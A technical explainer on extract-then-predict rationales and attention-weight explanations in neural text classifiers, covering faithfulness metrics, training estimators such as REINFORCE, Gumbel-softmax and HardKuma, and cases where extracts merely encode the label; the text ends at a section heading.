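# Extract-then-predict rationales and attention-weight explanations in text classifiers

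## Text classifiers, rationales and faithful explanations

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one or more classes from a fixed list. For example, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative", or match a court case to the articles of law at issue. Most classifiers in current research are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and output a label without a reason. Two families of methods try to supply the reason by pointing to words in the text. In the first, one component extracts a short piece of the text and another predicts the label from that piece alone. In the second, a single classifier receives the whole text, and its attention weights, which are numbers it computes while making its prediction, are taken as a measure of how much each word mattered.

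Both build on the way such a network computes. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers. The network's layers then combine these vectors to produce a new vector for each token, its hidden state. In a recurrent network, which processes the text in order, the hidden state at word t depends on that word's vector and the previous hidden state: h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1}). *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) uses a network of this kind, whose final layer turns the last hidden state into a number between 0 and 1. In a transformer, now the usual design, each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of all the other tokens. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses a transformer called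 LegalBERT. Its final layer takes the hidden state of a special marker that stands for the whole document and computes a probability for each of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights.

After this mixing, a hidden state contains information about other words as well as its own. For example, the hidden state at "good" in "not good" can also encode the negation. This makes it harder to tell which word the classifier used.

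Accuracy on test data is not enough either, because a classifier can be right for a poor reason. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes a result from two earlier studies of BERT, a widely used transformer. Sentiment classifiers built on BERT and trained on film reviews learned to ignore most of a review whenever it contained a numeric rating such as "3 out of 10". To find such a shortcut, a developer needs an explanation that is true of the classifier, whether or not the explanation looks sensible.

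### Rationales

Marking words as reasons began with human annotators. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) asked annotators to highlight "rationales", the words and phrases in a film review that showed why someone should or should not see the film. They gave "The romance was enchanting" as one model answer for a positive review. One of the three researchers marked 1,800 reviews, highlighting between eight and nine phrases per review on average.

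The highlighted phrases were meant to improve training. From each review the team made contrast examples, which were copies with one highlighted phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The same experiments were early evidence that human rationales can leave out a good deal of usable evidence, because a classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed. Annotators also differed in how much they marked. Four people working on the same reviews averaged between 5 and 11 phrases per review.

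Lei and colleagues had a model find rationales instead of an annotator. A rationale here is a subset of the input's words offered as the reason for a prediction. The model saw no human rationales and was guided by the requirements that the selected words form short, coherent pieces of text and suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. A list of zeros and ones, called the mask, records which words belong to the rationale. For the sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb", the mask 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 selects "acting is superb".

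This is hard selection, in which each word is either kept or dropped. Soft weighting instead gives every word a share of the total weight. "Superb" might receive 0.50, "acting" 0.20, "drags" 0.13 and the other five words the remaining 0.17. These weights rank the words, but even a word with a weight near zero is part of the computation, so someone has to choose a cut-off to get a rationale.

### Two ways of pointing at words

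Extract-then-predict models use hard selection. An extractor processes the full text and produces the mask, and a predictor then classifies the text from the selected words alone. If the extractor passes on only "acting is superb", the predictor has no access to the words about the dragging plot. The names of the two parts vary between papers. Lei and colleagues call the extractor the generator and the predictor the encoder, while DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, call the extractor the encoder and the predictor the decoder.

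Attention-based explanation keeps the whole input. The classifier computes a hidden state for each word, gives each hidden state a weight, and bases its prediction on the weighted average. The explanation shows these weights, usually as a heat map over the text. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers introduced attention to help networks handle long sequences and only later took the weights as a measure of importance. The weights are part of the computation, but they apply to hidden states, while the heat map displays them over words.

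Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, class both extract-then-predict rationales and attention-weight explanations as joint methods, because the part that produces the explanation belongs to the classifier and is trained with it. Post-hoc methods use a separate procedure to explain a classifier that is already trained. LIME, for example, deletes random subsets of the words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results.

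### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities of explanations that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction.

Suppose a film review complains of a dull script and wooden acting and ends with "3 out of 10", and the classifier relies only on the score. A heat map highlighting "dull" and "wooden" would persuade almost any reader, but it would misrepresent what the classifier used. A faithful heat map would highlight "3 out of 10", and the developer could see from it that the classifier has learned to rely on scores instead of the rest of the review.

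Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system whose false explanations help its users. It highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the explanations that look better, and they make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Improved user performance therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. The harm of unfaithful explanations is clearest in their example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it gives the judge an unfounded reason to trust the prediction.

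They therefore argue that evaluations should not rely on people to judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was true of the model would already understand the model. They also argue that the test should not depend on the correct labels, because wrong predictions need faithful explanations as much as right ones do. Agreement with human rationales does not establish faithfulness either. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model can reach the same answer as a person in a different way, for instance by using quirks of grammar that happen to correlate with the label.

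Jacovi and Goldberg also argued against treating faithfulness as either present or absent. An explanation simplifies the model's computation, so there will always be some input on which the two differ. They proposed assessing how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

Later work has kept the distinction but has not settled how to measure it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. The proxies they use instead rest on different assumptions, so conclusions vary between tasks and models. Plausible but false explanations are now also a danger with language models that explain themselves in prose. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found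 these models' explanations persuasive even when the prediction was wrong.

Researchers can test explanations against a known answer by planting tokens that determine the label. Bastings and colleagues inserted made-up tokens into copies of real reviews and set the labels by those tokens alone. Classifiers trained on a mixture of the real reviews and the altered copies scored at least 99.7% on test sets where only the planted tokens predicted the label, while classifiers without that training scored 50%, no better than chance. The classifiers trained on the mixture must have used the planted tokens, so a faithful explanation has to rank those tokens at the top. Zhou and colleagues also flipped some of the original labels at random, so that a classifier could no longer reach high accuracy from the original content alone. Such tests come about as close to ground truth as the field gets, though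 a method that finds a planted token may still miss the subtler cues of ordinary text.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

For ordinary text, where nobody knows the true reasons, the usual proxy is erasure: remove words and see how the prediction moves. DeYoung and colleagues turned this into two scores for ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales. Let x be the text, r the rationale, and j the class that the model predicts from the full text, and let m(·)_j be the probability that the model gives to that class. Then

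sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j

where x∖r is the text with the rationale removed, in effect the contrast example of Zaidan and colleagues. Sufficiency is the drop in probability when only the rationale remains, so smaller is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale disappears, so larger is better. Both follow the class the model predicted, right or wrong, and so respect the rule against using correct labels.

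Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 on a full review, 0.85 on the rationale alone and 0.40 on the rest of the review. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The rationale alone produces nearly the same probability as the full review, and removing it would make a two-class classifier switch to "negative".

A rationale can score well on sufficiency and poorly on comprehensiveness. If the reviewer praises the film twice and the rationale covers only one of the passages, the model might still give 0.88 on the remaining text. Sufficiency stays at 0.05 while comprehensiveness falls to 0.02, because the rationale is enough for the prediction but leaves out other evidence that is also enough. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after the rationale was removed, which counts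 against the explanation.

The formulas require each word to be either in the rationale or out of it, so soft weights need an extra step. DeYoung and colleagues describe two solutions. The first keeps the k highest-weighted tokens, where k is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. The second, which they used for their reported results, repeats the calculation for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the drops, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

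ERASER scores plausibility separately, by overlap with human rationales. Precision is the share of selected words that people also marked, recall is the share of human-marked words that the model selected, and F1 combines the two.

Researchers still use sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In 2026, El Kacemi and colleagues applied them to explanations of LegalBERT's predictions and found that a training penalty intended to reduce stereotyping worsened sufficiency in all five training runs, while classification performance stayed the same. Both scores have weaknesses. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports ways to inflate them without changing the classifier's accuracy score, and *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) found that human rationales do not necessarily score well on them. The 2020 paper also reverses the sign of sufficiency so that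 higher is better, which means scores from different papers need checking before they are compared.

### The beer reviews

Much of the early work on extracted rationales used reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where members rate beers. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, collected 1,586,259 of them. Each has free text and five ratings, for look, smell, taste, feel (or palate) and the beer overall. According to Stanford's *Web data* page, the reviews run from 1998 to 2011 and have a median length of 126 words; Stanford no longer distributes them, at BeerAdvocate's request.

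Beer reviewers tend to discuss one aspect at a time. In an example from McAuley and colleagues, six sentences deal in turn with look, smell, feel, taste, taste again and the overall impression. The team wanted every sentence in 1,000 reviews, 9,245 sentences in total, labelled by aspect. Crowd workers' labels agreed with the researchers' own in only about 30% of cases. Two annotators hired for their knowledge of beer then labelled the same reviews independently and reached a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

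These labels are useful for testing rationales because each review has several ratings, each with its own evidence. A model that selects "velvety body" to predict a beer's smell rating has clearly picked the wrong words, whereas in a review with a single label, almost any favourable phrase can pass as the reason for a positive prediction. Lei and colleagues used 994 of the annotated reviews as a test set and measured precision, the share of selected words that fell in sentences about the target aspect. The check is coarse because the annotators labelled whole sentences by topic and did not mark the words that justify a high or low rating.

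The ratings are also correlated. Lei and colleagues report an average correlation of 63.5% between aspects, with a maximum of 79.1% between taste and the overall score. A model can therefore predict the smell rating fairly well from praise of the taste. To weaken the correlation, Lei and colleagues predicted each aspect's rating from the other four and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors, which left between 80,000 and 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped taste from the test because it remained too strongly correlated with the overall score. Without such filtering, low precision could mean either that the method pointed to words the model did not use or that the model did predict the smell rating from what the reviewer wrote about the taste.

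## How extract-then-predict models are built and trained

Lei and colleagues trained their model on beer reviews that came with ratings but no marks showing which words supported them. The extractor therefore had to learn its selections indirectly, from how close the predictor came to the reviewer's rating when given only the selected words. Later models mostly keep this arrangement but change how the training signal reaches the extractor. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still describes the arrangement as a game between two players, one that selects and one that classifies.

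### The extractor and the predictor

The extractor contains two recurrent networks, one running forwards through the text and the other backwards. At each word t the model joins their two hidden states and turns the result into a selection probability:

p(z_t = 1 | x) = σ(W[h_t^forward ; h_t^backward] + b)

Here x is the text, z_t is the mask's entry for word t, W and b are learned numbers, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The two networks together cover the whole text, so the probability for one word can depend on words far from it. This also makes degeneration possible, in which the extractor signals the label through words that are not evidence for it.

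Suppose the text is "a very pleasant amber color tastes flat" and the extractor gives its seven words the probabilities 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3. During training, the model draws a one for each word with the given probability and a zero otherwise, and the seven draws form the mask. The mask 0 1 1 1 1 0 0, which selects "very pleasant amber color", comes up about 12% of the time. Another pass over the same text will probably produce a different mask.

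The predictor is a separate recurrent network with its own parameters. Lei and colleagues rescaled the site's star ratings to run from 0 to 1, so their model predicts a number rather than a class. The same design works for classification with a different error term.

The simpler version of the extractor draws each mask entry independently given the probabilities, so the probability of a mask is the product of the probabilities of its entries. This makes whole phrases hard to select. If "amber" and "color" each have a probability of 0.5, independent draws will split the pair half the time. Lei and colleagues therefore also built a recurrent extractor, which uses an additional hidden state to track earlier selections, so the probability for each word becomes p(z_t | x, z_1, …, z_{t−1}). This extractor could raise the probability of "color" to 0.9 after selecting "amber" and lower it to 0.1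 after dropping "amber", which would split the pair only 10% of the time.

The recurrent extractor learned faster than the independent extractor in the experiments, but its final precision was only 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points higher. Both did better than an attention baseline.

### The cost of an extract

For each sampled mask the model computes a cost with three terms:

cost(z, x, y) = (prediction from the selected words − y)² + λ1 Σ z_t + λ2 Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

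The first term is the squared error against the rating y, which is low when the predictor can recover the rating from the extract. The second adds λ1 for every selected word. Without it, the extractor could select the entire text, which would leave an ordinary model with no explanation. The third adds λ2 for every switch between selected and unselected words, so one phrase of four words adds a smaller penalty than four scattered words. Selecting nothing would minimise the two penalties if they were the only terms.

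Some invented numbers show how the terms trade off. Let the target for the fragment above be 0.9, with λ1 = 0.01 and λ2 = 0.02. The published formula leaves z_0 undefined, so the count here begins from an unselected start. If the extractor selects words 2 to 5, "very pleasant amber color", and the predictor outputs 0.80, then

cost = (0.80 − 0.90)² + 4 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09

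If it selects words 3, 5 and 7, "pleasant", "color" and "flat", and the predictor outputs 0.85, then

cost = (0.85 − 0.90)² + 3 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.0025 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.1325

The scattered selection is shorter and gives the better prediction, but its five switches give it a higher total loss. With smaller penalties, its total loss is lower than the phrase's. Lei and colleagues tried λ1 values of 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004 and set λ2 to twice λ1. At λ1 = 0.0003, the total loss would be 0.0124 for the phrase and 0.0064 for the scattered words. Real reviews are much longer, averaging about 145 words, so even these small weights add up. The length of a 19-word extract would alone add about 0.006 to the loss, compared with a mean squared error of about 0.009 for their best model on the full text.

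The weights control length only indirectly, so a developer who wants extracts of 10% of the words has to train with several values of λ1 and check the extract length each one produces. Lei and colleagues tuned λ1 until their models selected about 13% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

The error term compares the prediction from the rationale with the reviewer's rating, so it also differs slightly from the stated aim of nearly matching the full-text prediction. Training uses no full-text prediction, whereas the sufficiency score starts from the full-text prediction.

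### Why sampling blocks ordinary gradients

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Software calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes these rates of change by multiplying derivatives backwards through the network, step by step.

Backpropagation works as usual for the predictor, because once the model has drawn a mask, the selected words are simply the predictor's input. The extractor's parameters affect the loss only through the draw, which has no derivative that backpropagation can use. If the probability of selecting "amber" rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the sampled mask entry almost always stays the same, and so does the loss. Occasionally the entry flips and the loss jumps.

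The average cost over all possible masks does change smoothly with the probabilities, and this average is what Lei and colleagues minimise. Computing it exactly is out of the question for real texts. Seven words have 128 possible masks, but a review of 145 words has more than 10^43. They therefore rewrite the gradient so that sampling can estimate it. With θ_g for the extractor's parameters,

∂E[cost(z, x, y)] / ∂θ_g

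= Σ_z cost(z, x, y) · ∂p(z|x)/∂θ_g

= Σ_z cost(z, x, y) · ∂p(z|x)/∂θ_g · p(z|x)/p(z|x)

= Σ_z cost(z, x, y) · ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ_g · p(z|x)

= E[cost(z, x, y) · ∂log p(z|x)/∂θ_g]

The first line becomes a sum because the average weights each mask's cost by its probability, and for a given mask only the probability depends on θ_g. Multiplying by p/p allows the next step, since the derivative of log p is 1/p times the derivative of p. The last line is again an average over masks drawn from the extractor, so the model can estimate it by drawing a few masks, computing the bracketed product for each and taking the mean. This is the REINFORCE, or score-function, estimator. It is correct on average and does not need a derivative through the draw.

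Individual estimates can still be far off, however. For an independent extractor, the derivative of log p(z|x) with respect to a word's score (the input to σ) is z_t − p_t. With the costs from the example and a probability of 0.5 for "amber", selecting "very pleasant amber color" gives an estimate of 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this sample lowers the score for "amber", even though its mask has the lower cost. The scattered selection, which omits "amber", gives 0.1325 × (−0.5) ≈ −0.066 and raises the score. Only the average of the two, about −0.011, raises the score because the mask with "amber" has the lower cost.

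Subtracting a baseline removes much of this noise. If the model subtracts 0.11125, the mean of the two costs, both samples give about −0.011 and raise the score. Jang, Gu and Poole review several such corrections in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). Lei and colleagues mention them as a possible addition to their own method.

Even with a baseline, every word in the text shares the same loss, so "very" gets as much credit for a good mask as "pleasant". The estimator can separate them only by averaging over many masks in which one appears without the other. According to Jang and colleagues, the estimator's variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions sampled, which here is the number of words. The variance also depends on the loss function. In an example from *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), the loss is always 100, so the true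 gradient is zero, but single samples still give large estimates in one direction or the other.

REINFORCE worked on the beer reviews, where precision was low in the early rounds of training and rose after a few more. But Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, found it unstable, with widely varying results. Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, describe sampling-based training in general as brittle, sensitive to its settings and variable between runs.

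### Gumbel-softmax

The method that largely replaced REINFORCE starts with a different way of drawing the same mask. For each word, this procedure adds independent random numbers from the Gumbel distribution to the log-probabilities of selecting and dropping the word, then chooses the option with the larger total. This selects the word with exactly the intended probability. Each random number is computed as g = −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the randomness comes from outside the network. Only the choice of the larger total still blocks the gradient.

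Jang and colleagues replaced that choice with a smooth function, the softmax. For two options it reduces to

m = σ((log p − log(1 − p) + g_1 − g_0) / τ)

where p is the selection probability, g_1 and g_0 are the random numbers for selecting and dropping, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The result m lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with p, so backpropagation can carry the predictor's error through it to the extractor. This also eases the problem of credit, because each word now gets its own derivative.

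Suppose p is 0.7 and the two random numbers differ by −0.4. At a temperature of 5, m is 0.52, which barely favors selection. At 1 it is 0.61, and at 0.1 it is 0.99, which is close to full selection. Lowering the temperature brings the soft mask closer to the hard one but makes the gradients noisier. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training.

*The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which introduced the same distribution independently, notes that these gradients have low variance and are unbiased for the smoothed problem, but are biased for the original problem with hard choices. Despite this bias, they have worked well in practice. Jang and colleagues tested them on images rather than text, training networks to fill in the lower half of handwritten digits. With binary variables, Gumbel-softmax reached a test loss of 58.5, where lower is better,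 compared with 72.0 for the score-function estimator, even though the latter used a form of variance reduction.

For rationales, the soft mask also has the drawback of soft weighting, because during training a word with a mask value of 0.05 still reaches the predictor at 5% strength. The straight-through version rounds m to zero or one before it reaches the predictor, and uses the derivative of the unrounded m in the backward pass. The predictor gets a hard selection, but the gradient does not match the mask in use.

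Straight-through Gumbel-softmax is now a common choice. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call Gumbel-softmax a standard component of rationale extraction, and *MIL-BERT* (2026) likewise treats REINFORCE as the tool that preceded it. Dai and Goebel lower the temperature from 5 to 0.1 over the course of training, and they control length with a target:

length penalty = (number of selected tokens − target share × text length)²

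Unlike λ1 in the original cost, this penalises extracts that are too short as well as those that are too long. The tests used IMDB film reviews, cut or padded to 256 tokens, with a target of extracting about 10% of the tokens. With BERT Base as both extractor and predictor, the model reached an accuracy of 0.912 from 9.7% of the tokens, compared with 0.914 for BERT Base on the full reviews. With the smaller BERT Mini, accuracy fell further, from 0.877 to 0.863.

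Better gradients did not remove the difficulty of training two networks that depend on each other. The extractor needs a competent predictor to learn which extracts are good, and the predictor needs good extracts to become competent. This can lead to interlocking, in which the two settle on poor extracts together. Dai and Goebel address this by training a small model partly to match the selection probabilities and predictions of a larger one that has already learned to extract. BERT Mini trained this way reached an accuracy of 0.892, higher than its accuracy on the full text. FRESH, a method from 2020, drops joint training altogether. It takes extracts from a classifier that is already trained and fits a separate predictor to them.

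### HardKuma and a target length

Gumbel-softmax without rounding never produces an exact zero, so it cannot drop a word completely. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, wanted a smooth sample that could. They built it from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, a and b. The extractor outputs values of a and b for each word instead of a single probability.

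Drawing the mask takes three steps, beginning with a random number u between 0 and 1:

k = (1 − (1 − u)^{1/b})^{1/a}

t = l + (r − l)k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

The first line turns u into a Kumaraswamy sample. The second stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, for instance to l = −0.1 and r = 1.1. The third clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives t = −0.057 and therefore a mask value of 0, u = 0.5 gives 0.575, and u = 0.9 gives 1. Over many draws, about 16% of the values are exactly 0, 21% are exactly 1 and 64% lie in between. Bastings, Aziz and Titov call the result the HardKuma distribution.

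Since u comes from outside the network, backpropagation can pass through all three lines to a and b. The clipping function is flat below 0 and above 1, so a word whose value was clipped gets no gradient from the prediction error on that draw. A later draw for the same word may fall between 0 and 1, where the gradient does pass through.

Length no longer depends on the draw at all. The probability that a word's mask value is exactly 0 has a closed formula in a and b, so the expected number of selected words is

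Σ (1 − P(z_i = 0))

which the model can compute and differentiate without sampling. A word that was clipped on a particular draw still gets a gradient from this term. The expected number of switches has a similar formula.

The developer then sets a target for the share of text to select, and training adjusts the penalty weight to meet it, raising the weight when the extracts are too long and lowering it when they are too short. This technique, called Lagrangian relaxation, removes the need to set λ1 by trial and error. On the beer reviews, the model selected the requested 13% for look and 7% for smell and palate. When the team tried the same technique with REINFORCE and ordinary zero-or-one draws, training became unstable and the model sometimes ended up selecting every word.

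The words HardKuma selected also matched the sentence labels better. Its precision for the palate ratings was 89.8%, compared with 80.5% for the team's own reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' model. The gaps were smaller for look (3.3 points) and smell (1.7 points). On film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, HardKuma reached 45.8% accuracy using about 40% of the words. The REINFORCE model reached 42.2%, and a model given the full sentence reached 47.4%.

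These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the gradient, because the HardKuma models also differed in their length control. Their masks were also not fully binary. At test time, the model assigns each word a value of 0, 1 or something in between, whichever is most probable, and passes on words with intermediate values at partial strength. The evaluation counts any word with a non-zero value as selected, so some words in a HardKuma rationale may have contributed much less than others, and a simple highlight would not show this difference.

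### The information bottleneck

Paranjape and colleagues changed the length term instead of the distribution. Their starting point is the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing an input X into a representation Z that helps to predict a label Y. One minimises

I(X, Z) − β I(Z, Y)

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another and β sets the balance. A good Z keeps little of the input but most of what bears on the label. When Z is an extract from the text, this is close to the original wish for rationales that are short and sufficient.

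Neither quantity is practical to compute, so the team derived a replacement for training:

loss = −log q(y | selected text) + β Σ KL(p(m_j | x) ‖ π)

Here q is the probability the predictor gives to the correct label, and m_j is the mask entry for sentence j, since the paper's main model selects whole sentences. π is a selection probability fixed in advance, such as 0.2. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the extractor's probability of selecting a sentence departs from π.

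With π = 0.2, a sentence to which the extractor also gives a probability of 0.2 adds nothing to the second (KL) term. A sentence it is nearly certain to drop, with a probability of 0.01, adds 0.18, and one it is nearly certain to select, with a probability of 0.9, adds 1.15. The KL term therefore penalizes any firm decision, but penalizes selecting far more than dropping, so the extractor makes a firm decision only when that improves the prediction enough to offset the penalty. Training on the KL term alone would give every sentence a probability of 0.2 and produce random extracts.

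The compression argument has a gap, which Paranjape and colleagues acknowledge. The KL term discourages the mask from depending on the text, but a mask that always selects the whole input doesn't depend on the text either. Only a small, fixed π rules this out. When they let the model learn π without an added penalty for raising it, the model selected 96% to 98% of the sentences.

During training, the extractor draws a zero-or-one variable for each sentence and relaxes it with Gumbel-softmax at a fixed temperature of 0.7. At test time, it ranks the sentences by probability instead of sampling and keeps the top share π, so a document of 20 sentences with π = 0.2 always yields four.

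The sampled masks stayed near the target length. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, the target π was 0.20 and the bottleneck model selected 22% of the sentences on average. A comparison model with a conventional penalty, which applied only above the target length, selected 4%. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, the target was 25%, and the bottleneck model selected 26% while the comparison model selected 11%. The bottleneck model also predicted better when both models' extracts were the same length at test time, though not always by much. On film reviews, its F1 score was 84.0, compared with 81.8 for the comparison model and 91.0 for a model given the full review.

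The team closed part of that remaining gap by using human rationales. They marked sentences in 25% of the training examples using these rationales, and replaced the KL term with one that rewards the extractor for selecting the marked sentences. On FEVER, which asks whether a document supports a claim, F1 rose from 84.7 to 88.8, compared with 89.5 with the full text. On film reviews, F1 rose less, from 84.0 to 85.4.

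The sampling distribution and the length term are separate choices. Paranjape and colleagues also combined their KL term with the Kumaraswamy distribution, and the task score rose by about two points on film reviews and one point on FEVER.

### Extraction without sampling

Guerreiro and Martins dispensed with random draws altogether. In SPECTRA the extractor gives each word a score s_i, and an optimisation step inside the network finds the mask that maximises

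Σ s_i z_i + Σ r_{i,i+1} z_i z_{i+1} − ½ Σ z_i²

subject to a limit on the total, such as 20% of the text length. The second sum adds a bonus r whenever two neighbouring words are both selected, which does the work of the switching penalty λ2. The squared term makes the solution suitable for backpropagation, and it tends to leave many entries at exactly zero.

The same text and parameters always produce the same mask, so there is no sampling noise. The length limit holds for every text, not just on average. Mask entries can still take values between 0 and 1 during training, as with HardKuma. Guerreiro and Martins report that the method generally matched or beat earlier ones in prediction and in agreement with human rationales, and that its results varied less between runs.

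## What a prediction made only from the extract guarantees

Extract-then-predict models train their extractors in different ways, but they all classify from the selected words alone. Let e(x) be the mask that the extractor produces for a text x, let e(x) ⊙ x be the text with every unselected word blanked out, and let P be the predictor. The model's output is

ŷ = P(e(x) ⊙ x)

If two texts x and x′ yield the same extract (e(x) ⊙ x = e(x′) ⊙ x′), the predictor gives the same output for both. An unselected word therefore cannot reach the predictor directly. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this property "certification of exclusion" and counts it as a particular advantage of the design.

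Two texts may need to share more than the selected words to have the same extract. Many models replace unselected words with blanks, so the predictor also receives the positions of the selected words, and these must match too. With fractional masks such as HardKuma's, the weights must also match.

### How an unselected word can change the prediction

The text x appears twice in the formula, once masked as the predictor's input and once in full as the extractor's input. Changing an unselected word can change the mask, which can change the prediction, so the guarantee covers the predictor but not the whole model.

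*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates this with an invented review of a film about the history of Iran, which the reviewer found interesting but disappointingly short. Suppose that "Iran" predicts a negative label more reliably than "disappointed" does, but that the extractor has learned to imitate human rationales, in which people avoid giving a country's name as a reason. The extractor can then select "disappointed" because the text mentions Iran. The predictor outputs "negative" from that one word, and a reader would assume that the model had misunderstood a mild complaint. But replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive.

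*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that training can even favour leaving out a feature that determines which others matter. In its example of patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury, determines which other examination best predicts whether the patient will die. If troponin is high, heart imaging matters most, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An extractor can use the troponin value to choose the right examination and then pass on only that examination's result. The predictor can apply the right rule based on the type of result it receives, so adding the troponin value would only increase the length penalty. The paper proves that the best solution omits such deciding features when each branch of the decision uses a different set of features. In a test on artificial data where one of eleven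 numbers always determined which of the others mattered, three jointly trained models selected that number in only 24% to 62% of cases.

Extractors for real text are hard to predict too. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a REINFORCE model and a HardKuma model on film-review sentences, then replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". In a human check of 100 replacements, 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and in all 91 the same rationale still supported the prediction. Even when the prediction stayed the same, the selection changed after 33.5% of replacements for HardKuma and 22.6% for REINFORCE. For HardKuma, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced, often five or more words away.

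Some of the HardKuma changes may be slight because its weights can be fractional. The study also excluded replacements that changed the prediction, so it measures unstable selection rather than the hidden influence in the Iran example. Still, people could not anticipate the selections. Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge studied ten examples, then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, compared with about 40 expected from guessing.

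### When the extract is only a code

In the extreme case, the extractor classifies the review itself, and the extract only encodes the answer. Suppose almost every review contains at least one comma and one full stop. The extractor learns to classify reviews from the full text, then selects a comma if the review is positive and a full stop if it is negative. It selects the comma from "Dark amber, with a thick head. Wonderful." and a full stop from "Pale, thin and flat. Dreadful." The predictor learns to output "positive" when it receives a comma and "negative" when it receives a full stop.

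Suppose the extractor classifies each review itself and signals its answer to the predictor through the punctuation it selects, such as a comma. If the extractor classifies 92% of new reviews correctly, the predictor also reaches 92% accuracy. The extract is sufficient, because the predictor needs nothing else to reproduce the extractor's answer. It also incurs little of the usual penalties. With λ1 = 0.0003 and λ2 = 0.0006, the penalty is 0.0015 for one comma in the middle of a text and 0.0024 for a four-word phrase. The guarantee that the predictor used only the extract holds, since it saw only the comma. But the comma doesn't explain the decision, which depended on words such as "wonderful" and "dreadful" that the extractor read and left out.

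A stricter length limit does not stop an extractor from encoding the label in its choice of words. An extractor that selects one word from a 145-word review has 145 possible choices, and it needs only two to encode a two-class label. Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are classes, the best solution under a length penalty selects at most one feature.

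In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe a trained model of the original design that selected a single hyphen from a review and correctly predicted its negative aroma rating. The human rationale was a passage about stale cereal grains. The 2023 paper on rationale-input alignment reuses the example and calls it cherry-picked, so the example shows that such extracts occur but not how often.

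### Testing the words left behind

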